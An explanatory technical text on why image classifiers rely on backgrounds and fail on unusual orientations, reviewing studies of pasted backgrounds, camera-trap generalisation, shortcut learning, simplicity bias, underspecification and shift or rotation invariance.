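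### Training on random backgrounds

If a network relies on the link between objects and backgrounds, breaking that link in the training set should help. Xiao and colleagues trained the same type of network on different versions of ImageNet-9 and tested each network on every version. In one test version, all the objects in a class had backgrounds from the wrong class, always the next one on the list. The table gives accuracy in percent.

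| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.95 | 73.80 | 53.58 | 48.77 |
| Pasted, same-class backgrounds | 75.01 | 74.40 | 51.36 | 45.41 |
| Pasted, random-class backgrounds | 73.23 | 71.33 | 71.53 | 71.09 |

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy by about 18 points on images with random backgrounds and 22 points on images with next-class backgrounds. The background gap fell from 20 points to zero. But accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by nearly 13 points, from 85.95% to 73.23%.

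About 11 of the 13 points in that drop seem to come from training on pasted pictures, and fewer than 2 from making the backgrounds random. The network in the middle row also trained on pasted pictures, but with backgrounds that suited the objects, and it still scored only 75.01% on ordinary photographs. Better cut-outs, or a mixture of pasted and ordinary pictures, might avoid much of the drop.

### How far the background is from the object

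ImageNet-9 has only two main conditions, a background from the right class or one from a random class. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested the cases in between. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes and 1,137 background photographs. To make the backgrounds, they erased the main object from each photograph, filled the hole with an image-editing model and checked the results by eye. For the main experiment, they pasted up to four objects from every class, one at a time, onto each of 260 backgrounds, producing 953,862 pictures.

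They needed a measure of how badly an object and a background match, and they took it from the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier stores a list of numbers, called weights, for each class. It multiplies the features of a picture by these weights to get the score for that class, so two classes with similar weights tend to score highly on similar pictures. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the weights of classes i and j, the distance between the classes is

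Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖).

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues calculated it for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked the classes by their distance from the object originally in the background, so other birds come first if that object was a hen.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points depending on the model, and by 14.5 on average. The models included older convolutional networks, newer transformers and CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and text together. Even the nearest ranks involve objects pasted into the wrong setting, so these figures leave out any accuracy already lost to the pasting.

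Some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others, and the harder ones might have appeared more often at the far end. When Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the objects' position and size and the difficulty of each background and cut-out, 9.9 points of the average decline remained.

The result could also be circular, because eight of the 35 models had helped to define the distance. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points for these eight, but it still fell by 13.3 points for 21 models from unrelated families. The pattern does depend on how distance is measured. When the researchers ranked classes by their positions in WordNet, a database of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose again. Most models also showed no steady decline under a similarity measure based on CLIP's text features. The result therefore applies to distance based on how classifiers sort the classes, and a person's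 sense of which pairings are odd may not predict the errors.

The decline is also an average over the 260 backgrounds, and for 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. These exceptions were more often scenes with people, rooms or streets, while nature scenes mostly followed the main trend. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a forest or a seashore creates stronger expectations about what belongs there than a room does, but they haven't tested this.

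### When the object is found and then lost

A wrong answer could mean that the network never detected the object, or that it did and the background outweighed it. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, which divides a picture into 196 patches and computes features for each one. The network also combines information from all the patches into a separate set of features, a kind of summary, which it uses to choose its answer. Applying the final layer to a single patch's features instead of the summary shows which class that patch supports.

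They did this for 75,000 pasted pictures, and the network classified 57.2% of them correctly. In 14.1% of the pictures, or about a third of all the errors, the network was wrong even though at least 20 patches supported exactly the right class. These errors were mostly near misses, with the right class among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of them. In the last layer, the patches' support for the object grew while the summary moved away from it.

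To see whether such errors could be corrected, the researchers wrote a rule that replaces the network's first answer with its second when the two scores are close, the classes are dissimilar, and the patches supporting the second answer form a tighter cluster than those supporting the first. The rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they had tuned it on the same pictures they used to measure that gain. With the same settings, it raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers.

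In the other two thirds of the errors, few or no patches supported the right class, and these errors account for most of the decline with distance. So most of the accuracy lost to a mismatched background is lost before the patches are combined, and a better way of combining them would recover only some of it.

### The same animals at new locations

Pasted pictures change the background on purpose, but they look artificial. Camera traps avoid that problem. Biologists leave these cameras outdoors, where heat or movement triggers them, so nobody chooses the moment or frames the shot. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 camera-trap pictures of 15 classes of animal, such as coyote and bobcat, from 20 locations in the American Southwest.

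They took an Inception-v3 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures taken at ten locations on even-numbered days. They tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine new locations. The same species live throughout the region, and the two test sets had a similar overall mix of classes, so label shift probably isn't the main explanation for any difference in performance between them.

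Excluding empty frames, the network got 19.06% of the pictures wrong at the known locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When Beery and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%.

Cropping roughly halved the gap in error rates between known and new locations, from 22 percentage points to 11. But the relative gap grew slightly. The error rate at new locations was 115% higher than at known ones for whole pictures and 140% higher for crops. If the background were the only cause, removing most of it should have brought the two error rates close together.

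A crop still includes some background around the animal. But locations also differ in lighting, camera type, and the distance and angle from which the camera photographs animals. At night, some cameras use infrared and others use a white flash. At a new location, the network mislabelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84.

Training on all the cropped pictures from the same ten locations, rather than a quarter of them, raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimated that a classifier needs 20 times as many training examples of a class to do as well on it at new locations as at known ones, but they based this on trend lines that fit the data loosely.

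Models were much better at finding animals in new locations than at identifying them. The object detectors that Beery and colleagues trained had an average precision of about 77% at known locations and 71% at new ones. This gap almost disappeared when the detectors used short bursts of pictures instead of single frames.

### The gap at new locations in 2026

Because of that finding, many current systems first locate the animal with a general detector, then identify the species from the cropped image with a separate classifier. MegaDetector, a common choice of detector, was trained on millions of camera-trap pictures from many projects.

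The closest recent equivalent to the 2018 comparison is *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026), which paired MegaDetector with a classifier for 28 British classes. Macro-F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1 for each species, then averages the scores. The system's macro-F1 was 0.958 on held-out pictures from its own archive and 0.850 on pictures from MammalWeb, a separate volunteer project.

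Part of that drop has little to do with location. Two of the 14 MammalWeb species had only three pictures each, and the system missed all three pictures of muntjac, a small deer. Without those two species, the average is about 0.91. MammalWeb also had 2,857 empty frames, while the archive pictures had none. The system reported an animal in 848 of the empty frames, mostly because the detector had drawn a box around background and the classifier had no "empty" class. The score was 0.931 on a smaller set from contributors whose pictures did not appear in the training archive.

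Moving to a new location therefore probably lowers performance by a few hundredths in this case, though the sets of species don't match exactly. For comparison, Fergus cites an older study of Canadian parks by Schneider and colleagues, in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

A similar system for African wildlife also did well. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) tested it on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, all from projects outside its training data, and it named the right species in 90.1% of them. Accuracy was 91.3% in desert, 89.4% in savanna and 89.7% in woodland, so it doesn't seem to depend on the look of one habitat. There is no score on the same measure for known locations, so the size of any gap between known and new locations is unknown.

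The same study shows how much the separate detector can matter. A single network trained on the same regional pictures to both find and name animals got only 55.6% right. It found no animal in about a quarter of the pictures, and when it did find one, it gave the right name 72% of the time.

A classifier with good average accuracy can still do badly at some locations. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model for recognising living things, at 546 cameras without training it on images from any of them. They gave the model images cropped to the animal with a margin of background, along with a list of the species expected at each camera. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

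Backgrounds also change at a single camera as plants grow and seasons pass. At 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues retrained the model in the simplest way on each camera's earlier pictures and tested it on later ones. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. They attribute the drop to having few pictures of some species and to changes in the scenery and in which animals came by. A more careful training method raised the average to 82.2%.

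In *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on cropped images of animals from two regions of Japan and tested them on a third, using each region in turn as the test. All four models did worst on Wakayama, where accuracy was 16 to 27 percentage points below the average for the other two regions. One model labelled hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer, the most common species, with confidence of about 0.97 to 0.99.

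None of these field studies isolates the effect of the background, because the regions and cameras differ in several ways at once. *SATOYAMACT* also compares unfamiliar regions only with each other, without a familiar region as a baseline. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) describes reliance on backgrounds as the suspected cause of poor results at new sites, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

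### Whether using the background is a mistake

When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. With the object erased, six of their models still identified it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Backgrounds are real evidence about objects (cows stand in pastures more often than on beaches), so one could argue that a good classifier should use them.

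Xiao and colleagues estimated how often the background helps a classifier and how often it hurts. A network trained on ordinary pictures classified about 35% of the test pictures correctly with their original background but incorrectly with a random one. The reverse happened for only about 3%. The 35% is probably too high, since pasting objects onto new backgrounds causes errors of its own. Even so, on photographs like those in the training set, the background helps far more often than it hurts.

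Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that people use context too, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. They didn't test people, but they argue that networks depend on backgrounds more, because most ImageNet pictures contain an object that a person can recognise on its own. Using the background is reasonable when the object is indistinct, but the pasting experiments show that a new background can change a classifier's answer even when the object's own pixels stay the same, which is harder to defend.

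Context is also safer when the user can see it and change it. SpeciesNet, a wildlife classifier, uses the country where a picture was taken to filter its answers, and the user can update that setting if the camera moves to another country. This kind of filter could have prevented two errors that Fergus found in another classifier, which labelled animals photographed in Britain as a raccoon and a chamois. A network that has learned to associate bobcats with a particular clearing has no such setting, and the user can't detect the problem from its accuracy at that clearing.

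## Why does training reward reliance on the background?

Training reduces a network's average loss, which depends only on its answers and the labels, so it doesn't favour the object over anything else that predicts the label. Answering "cow" because of the grass reduces the loss as much as giving the same answer because of the animal. If the background predicts the label more reliably than the object does, the rule with the lowest training error uses the background. Networks also rely on the background when the object's shape predicts the label perfectly, which is harder to explain.

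### Two cues for cows and camels

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the label, with grass behind a cow or sand behind a camel. The network correctly identifies the animal's shape only 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. (These figures are invented.) Assume that, within each class, mistakes in the two cues are independent.

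The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability q adds ln(q / (1 − q)) to the score of the class it points to:

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20

The classifier gives a camel shape on grass a score of 2.94 for "cow" and 2.20 for "camel", so it answers "cow". It follows the background whenever background and shape conflict, which happens in 14% of the training pictures. That 14% is made up of 9.5% where the background is right and 4.5% where shape is right, so following shape instead would lower training accuracy by five percentage points.

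The best rule for the training data is to label any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel, which scores 95%. The same rule scores 50% in a place where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often, and zero where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. A rule based on shape alone would score 90% in all three places. The background rule would still score higher, 95% to 90%, on a held-out test set from the same source, and more pictures of the same kind would only add evidence for it.

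The pasting experiments showed that real classifiers lose much less than this when the background changes. This is probably because the strength of the shape cue varies from picture to picture. A large, clear cow provides much more evidence than 2.20 and outweighs the sand behind it, so the background mainly decides the doubtful cases.

In the example, training would favour shape over the background as soon as the network could identify shape correctly more than 95% of the time. Actual training may need a wider margin. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses training that minimises average loss and concludes that a network learns the core features, which define the class, only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

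### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general account of this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. In their example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could solve this task by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects to other corners.

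Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network's design also mattered, because it gave each pixel position a separate weight. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over the picture, would have ruled out the location shortcut.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" traces shortcuts to two sources. The first is the data. Cows really do graze on grass, so a classifier can use the grass to identify the cow. The second is ordinary discriminative training, in which a model learns any features that separate the classes well enough. Animals also take shortcuts. The paper includes an experimenter's account of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

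### When shape is a perfect cue

Capping shape's accuracy at 90% may seem unfair, since people rarely mistake a cow for a camel. If shape identified every animal correctly, a classifier could reach zero training error without using the background. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) examined why classifiers still use the background in such cases.

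In a toy model, each picture is just two numbers, one for shape and one for background. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and always matches the label. The background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and agrees with the label with probability p. Every picture is therefore at one of the four corners of a square. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and labels the picture a cow if the sum is positive and a camel if it is negative. The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. On data like these, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, converges to this classifier as training time goes to infinity.

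For the four corners, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, even if 99% of cows stand on grass. The classifier depends only on the positions of the points, not on how many pictures share each position. So this toy model doesn't reproduce the failure. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two properties of real training that it leaves out.

One reason is what researchers call geometric skew. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that put every picture at least one unit on the correct side of the boundary. Pictures of real cows vary, and in tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the researchers found that the classifier needs larger weights when it has more pictures to separate, perhaps because bigger collections include harder examples. Cows on sand and camels on grass are few, so small shape weights are enough to separate them. The classifier therefore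 gets the smallest weights overall by using the background for the majority of pictures and modest shape weights for the exceptions.

Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the background, w, satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any cow one unit from the boundary. When the background is uncorrelated with the label, r is close to 1 and the upper limit on w is close to zero.

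Neural networks showed similar failures. In one test, the researchers tinted most of a set of cat and dog pictures bluish and the rest greenish, with no link between colour and animal. When every test picture was greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

The other property is statistical skew, which arises because real training stops after a finite time. It affects even the four corners. If the weights start near zero, every picture has about the same loss, and the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of label times cue. That average is 1 for shape and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the background, or 0.9 if p is 0.95. The background therefore gains nearly as much weight as shape in that step. Later steps reduce its share, but they are small because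 the losses are small by then. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's contribution relative to shape shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the relative contribution reached after a thousand units of time requires training for a million.

To isolate the effect of unbalanced data, researchers made two copies of each picture and added an artificial cue that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

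Longer training doesn't fully solve the problem. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports a model that still depended more on the shortcut than on a stable feature that predicted the label perfectly, even after the training loss had fallen to around one billionth. The model used the shortcut for most examples and overfitted to the exceptions. The paper attributes this to standard training, which tends towards max-margin solutions.

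Changing what the network has to learn gives further evidence. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained classifiers to model what examples of each class look like. These classifiers then pick the class that makes a new example most probable. They can't rely on the background alone, because they have to account for the whole picture. On Waterbirds, where water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training.

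The two Waterbirds classifiers also had very different networks, so a test on online comments that used the same network for both methods is a better comparison. In that test, the generative method raised accuracy on the worst group from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. In a toy model with a noisier core feature, the generative method did worse both in and out of distribution. The training objective clearly matters, but the generative method isn't always better.

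### Simplicity bias

Noticing green probably takes less computation than recognising the outline of a cow. Standard training tends to find simple rules. Researchers call this simplicity bias and often cite it to explain why networks do well on new data from the same source. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that this bias can also make a network ignore good evidence.

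Shah and colleagues defined the simplicity of a cue by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. For a simple cue, one class has positive values and the other negative, so a single cut separates them. For a more complex "slab" cue, the classes alternate in bands of values. They analysed a small network trained on data in which a simple cue and a three-band cue each predicted the class perfectly. They proved that training puts almost all the weight on the simple cue and leaves the weight on the other close to its random starting value.

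In a version of the experiment that used images, every photograph of a car had a handwritten zero above it, and every photograph of a truck had a handwritten one. Four standard image networks scored 100% by relying only on the digits. Shuffling the photographs did not change their answers, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

In another test, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while several seven-band cues were perfect. Small networks still relied entirely on the simple cue and scored about 95%. When the simple cue was removed, they learned the others and scored 100%. They had used a less reliable cue because it was simpler, whereas classifiers in the cow-and-camel example use the background because it is more reliable. Training therefore didn't find the best rule even for its own data.

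These datasets are deliberately extreme, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real pictures are simple in the same sense. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) disputes that networks fail to learn the complex features. It found that networks that did badly when the correlation no longer held had often learned the core features well, even when the spurious ones were much simpler. They did badly because the last layer gave the spurious features too much weight. Retraining that layer alone significantly reduced the reliance of large ImageNet networks on background and texture. This is consistent with the minority of errors in the previous section where the transformer had identified the right class in many patches.

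A proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, helps to explain how both results can occur. It concerns a two-layer network trained on a task where the true rule depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input is useful alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it confidently classifies the examples where the shortcut works, they produce almost no loss, and the signal that would teach the true rule fades. If λ is small enough, the network ends up right on nearly all the ordinary cases and wrong on nearly all the exceptions, even with enough data to have learned the true rule if there had been no shortcut.

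"Rare enough" is a strict condition here, because the share of exceptions has to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share fixed and large enough in simulations, the network did learn the true rule later on, without losing the shortcut. In their simplified model of one neuron, the weight on the true rule grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ) / λ).

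This is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning the true rule takes roughly three times as long in the second case. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had found a similar pattern in experiments. After long training, the part of the network that handled the spurious feature stayed strong when the correlation was high and weakened when it was low.

Developers can't just remove simplicity bias, because it also helps. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which building in a preference for simple functions improved results on image tasks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds other tasks for which a different degree of bias works better than the usual one.

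### Whether more data helps

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will switch from a shortcut to a better rule. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is L + N · D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. With little data, the simple rule is cheaper. The more complex rule takes over at

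N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

For example, if the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per picture, it needs fewer bits in total beyond 100,000 pictures. Some of those savings have to come from pictures with misleading backgrounds, so a more varied collection lets the shape rule reach that point with fewer pictures.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments, although real networks switched gradually. They also found that more data can make a network less robust. A network that had learned to use the digit's shape memorised watermarks when the training set was made larger still. The watermarks were complex but predicted the label even better than shape did.

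The effect of more data depends on which rule predicts best on the training distribution. In the cow-and-camel example, that rule is to classify by the background, and adding more similar pictures would not change that. The theory treats each cue as separate, and the experiments used artificial pictures, so we can't yet use the theory to predict how many photographs a real classifier would need.

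### Equal scores, different rules

In the star-and-moon pictures, shape and location predict the label equally well, so training error is the same whichever one the model uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural failure like the cow-and-camel example, where the rule that works everywhere scores worse in training. In an underspecified problem, that rule may score as well as any other, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

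They tested for this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, artificially damaged versions of those pictures, and ObjectNet.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
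| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On pixelated pictures, the copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much as on ordinary ones, and a copy's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of how well it would do. On ObjectNet, average accuracy was far below the ImageNet level, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Since all 50 copies did badly there, an unlucky seed can't explain the failure on unusual poses and settings. The cause must be something common to every run, such as the training pictures, the network's design or the objective. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing only the seed is a conservative test, and other changes that don't affect the ImageNet score might produce larger differences.

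The spread can be much wider in other fields. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech recognition model that differed only in their random seed. The runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on the new ones.

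## Why does a network not recognise an object it has only seen upright?

A network has trouble with unusual orientations because its training data contain almost nothing about them. It could still cope if its design treated a turned object as the same object, or if it learned from some objects how turning changes their appearance and applied this to others. Ordinary designs treat an object as the same only when it is shifted within the picture, and even then imperfectly. Networks do apply what they learn about turning to other objects, but mostly for orientations that look like a familiar view rotated within the picture.

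### What convolution provides

Most of the networks described so far are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, which gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The filter is the same everywhere, so if a bus moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's responses to it also move ten pixels to the right on the map. This is called equivariance, which means that the internal features change predictably when the input is transformed. Many networks then average each map over the whole picture, a step called global pooling. The average doesn't depend on where the bus is, so the network gives the same answer wherever the bus appears. Giving the same answer when the input is transformed is called invariance.

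Rotation has no such matching effect. A filter that detects vertical edges responds to the sides of an upright door. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, those sides become horizontal and the filter stops responding to them. A different filter may pick them up, but nothing in the design links the two, so later layers have to learn what each arrangement means separately. (Engineers can build the link in, but ordinary networks don't have it.)

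Turning an object in depth is harder still, because it also brings surfaces into view that the first picture didn't show.

### How a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Even for shifts, the argument above assumes that the network keeps the response at every position. To save computation, most networks keep only every second response in several of their layers, which is called subsampling. Take a row of four pixels, one of them bright, and keep only the first and third:

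| | Four pixels | First and third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Shifted left by one pixel | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network samples the first and third pixels of the row 0, 0, 1, 0, where 1 is a bright pixel. If the image shifts one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and the samples miss the bright pixel. The sampling theorem in signal processing requires samples to be at least twice as frequent as the fastest variation in the signal. The usual remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it. If each pixel becomes the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, the two rows become 0, ½, ½, 0 and ½, ½, 0, 0, and the samples add up to ½ in both cases.

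Blurring doesn't fully solve the problem in a neural network, because each layer also applies a nonlinear step, such as setting low values to zero. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives an example with a longer signal. After blurring and sampling, the original is 0, 4, 4, 0 and the shifted copy is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6.

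They also measured how often this matters, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and six networks. In one test, they cropped and scaled each picture as in training, then moved the crop diagonally by one pixel. One widely used version of ResNet-50 changed its top answer for 6% of the pictures, and another did so for 14%. In a second test, they shrank each picture to 100 pixels, placed it in a black frame of the normal size and moved it by one pixel. The rates for the same two versions rose to 20% and 29%. These are rates of change, not error rates, because some of the original answers were wrong.

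During training, developers routinely show a network each picture at many slightly different positions. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) concludes that such networks can learn to be invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that this learned invariance is limited to familiar kinds of picture. They rated how typical each test picture was by its similarity to the ten training pictures closest to it. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical pictures. It changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, although the researchers had cropped all the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures.

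Networks with added blurring still changed their answers for about 15% of the shrunken pictures. A network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as a comparable network with subsampling, but only on very small pictures, because the method takes too much computation for large ones. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic changes like these.

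### Small rotations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared the effects of shifting ImageNet pictures by up to 24 pixels, a little under a tenth of the width, and rotating them in the image plane by up to 30 degrees. They tested a ResNet-50 that classified 76.0% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

| Change | Accuracy with a random change | Accuracy with the worst change found |
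|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Random rotations reduced the network's accuracy about three times as much as random shifts did, as one would expect if the design helps with shifts alone. In the right-hand column, a picture counts as correct only if the network got it right at every setting in a grid, which has 775 settings for shifts and rotations together. The middle column is therefore a better guide to ordinary use. Still, for more than half of the pictures the network originally classified correctly, at least one of these modest changes made it fail.

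Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, but this loss can't be the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained a network on the bordered pictures. Its accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% with random changes.

### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

No training set shows every object from every side, but many show some objects from most sides. A network might learn from these how rotation changes an object's appearance, then recognise heavy furniture from an angle it has seen only in toys. Alcorn and colleagues' attempt to train on odd poses suggests that this doesn't happen, but they had only one 3D model per class. Later experiments varied how much the network was shown.

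In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) rendered street scenes with five models of car. They divided a quarter-turn of yaw into five ranges of 18 degrees, which gave 25 combinations of car and viewpoint. They kept five of these for testing, chosen so that each car and each viewpoint appeared once. The networks therefore trained on every car and every viewpoint, but never on, say, a Ford Thunderbird from the side. A second dataset had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions. The networks had to name both the object and the viewpoint.

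Madan and colleagues increased the number of combinations in the training set while keeping the number of pictures fixed at 3,400 for the cars and 70,000 for the toys. Performance on the unseen combinations rose substantially, and performance on the familiar ones fell somewhat. To test whether the gain came from a larger set being more likely to include a view close to the missing one, they ran a version that started with the closest views and added more and more distant ones. Performance on the unseen combinations still rose.

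The main score combined object and viewpoint accuracy, but one sometimes rose without the other. Two separate networks, one for each task, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network with shared layers, even when the separate ones had an eighth as many neurons.

To see why, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to one car whatever the viewpoint. They scored each neuron's selectivity S and its invariance I:

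S = (a − b) / (a + b)

I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response).

Here a is the neuron's average response to its preferred car, b is its average response to the other cars, and the highest and lowest responses are taken across viewpoints of the preferred car. The combined score, √(S · I), was higher in separate networks and rose with the variety of the training set, as accuracy did. A network that has to output the viewpoint can't discard it, which may be why sharing layers made the results worse. An ordinary classifier only labels objects, so it doesn't have that conflict.

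### Which new orientations a network can handle

Madan and colleagues left out one of five viewpoints of their cars. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, set a harder test. They trained each network on 200,000 rendered pictures to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 airplanes. The pictures showed between 10 and 40 of the objects from every side and the rest only in a narrow band of orientations. In one version, the band covered a full turn around one axis, but only about 6 degrees either way around the second and 14 around the third. They then tested the networks on the partly seen objects in all the other orientations.

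The more objects the network had seen from every side, the better it recognised those it had seen from only some sides. This held for airplanes, cars and abstract figures made of blocks, and for three convolutional networks and a transformer. It held even when the objects seen from every side were airplanes and the others were block figures.

The gains were confined to certain orientations, which Cooper and colleagues described with a formula. Any change of orientation is equivalent to a single turn by an angle φ about some axis e. If c is the direction in which the camera points, and both c and e have length one, two quantities describe how a new view relates to a familiar one:

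closeness = 1 − φ/π

in-plane score = |c · e|.

The in-plane score is 1 when the object turns about the camera's line of sight and 0 when it turns about an axis at right angles to that line. For each new orientation, the formula takes the best value of each quantity over all the familiar views. It also allows for views with matching outlines, such as an airplane seen from the front and from behind. The predictions correlated with the networks' accuracy across orientations at more than 0.8 in every condition. The researchers tuned the formula to maximise that correlation, but it has only a dozen adjustable numbers, so the tuning probably inflates the correlation only slightly.

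Accuracy was well above chance in the orientations the formula marked as favourable, and at or below chance in the others. As the number of fully seen objects grew, most of the improvement came in orientations that resembled in-plane rotations of familiar views. The networks could tell the fully seen objects apart from any side, so the unfavourable orientations did contain enough information to identify the objects. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because parts of an object hide others as it turns in depth, but they didn't test this.

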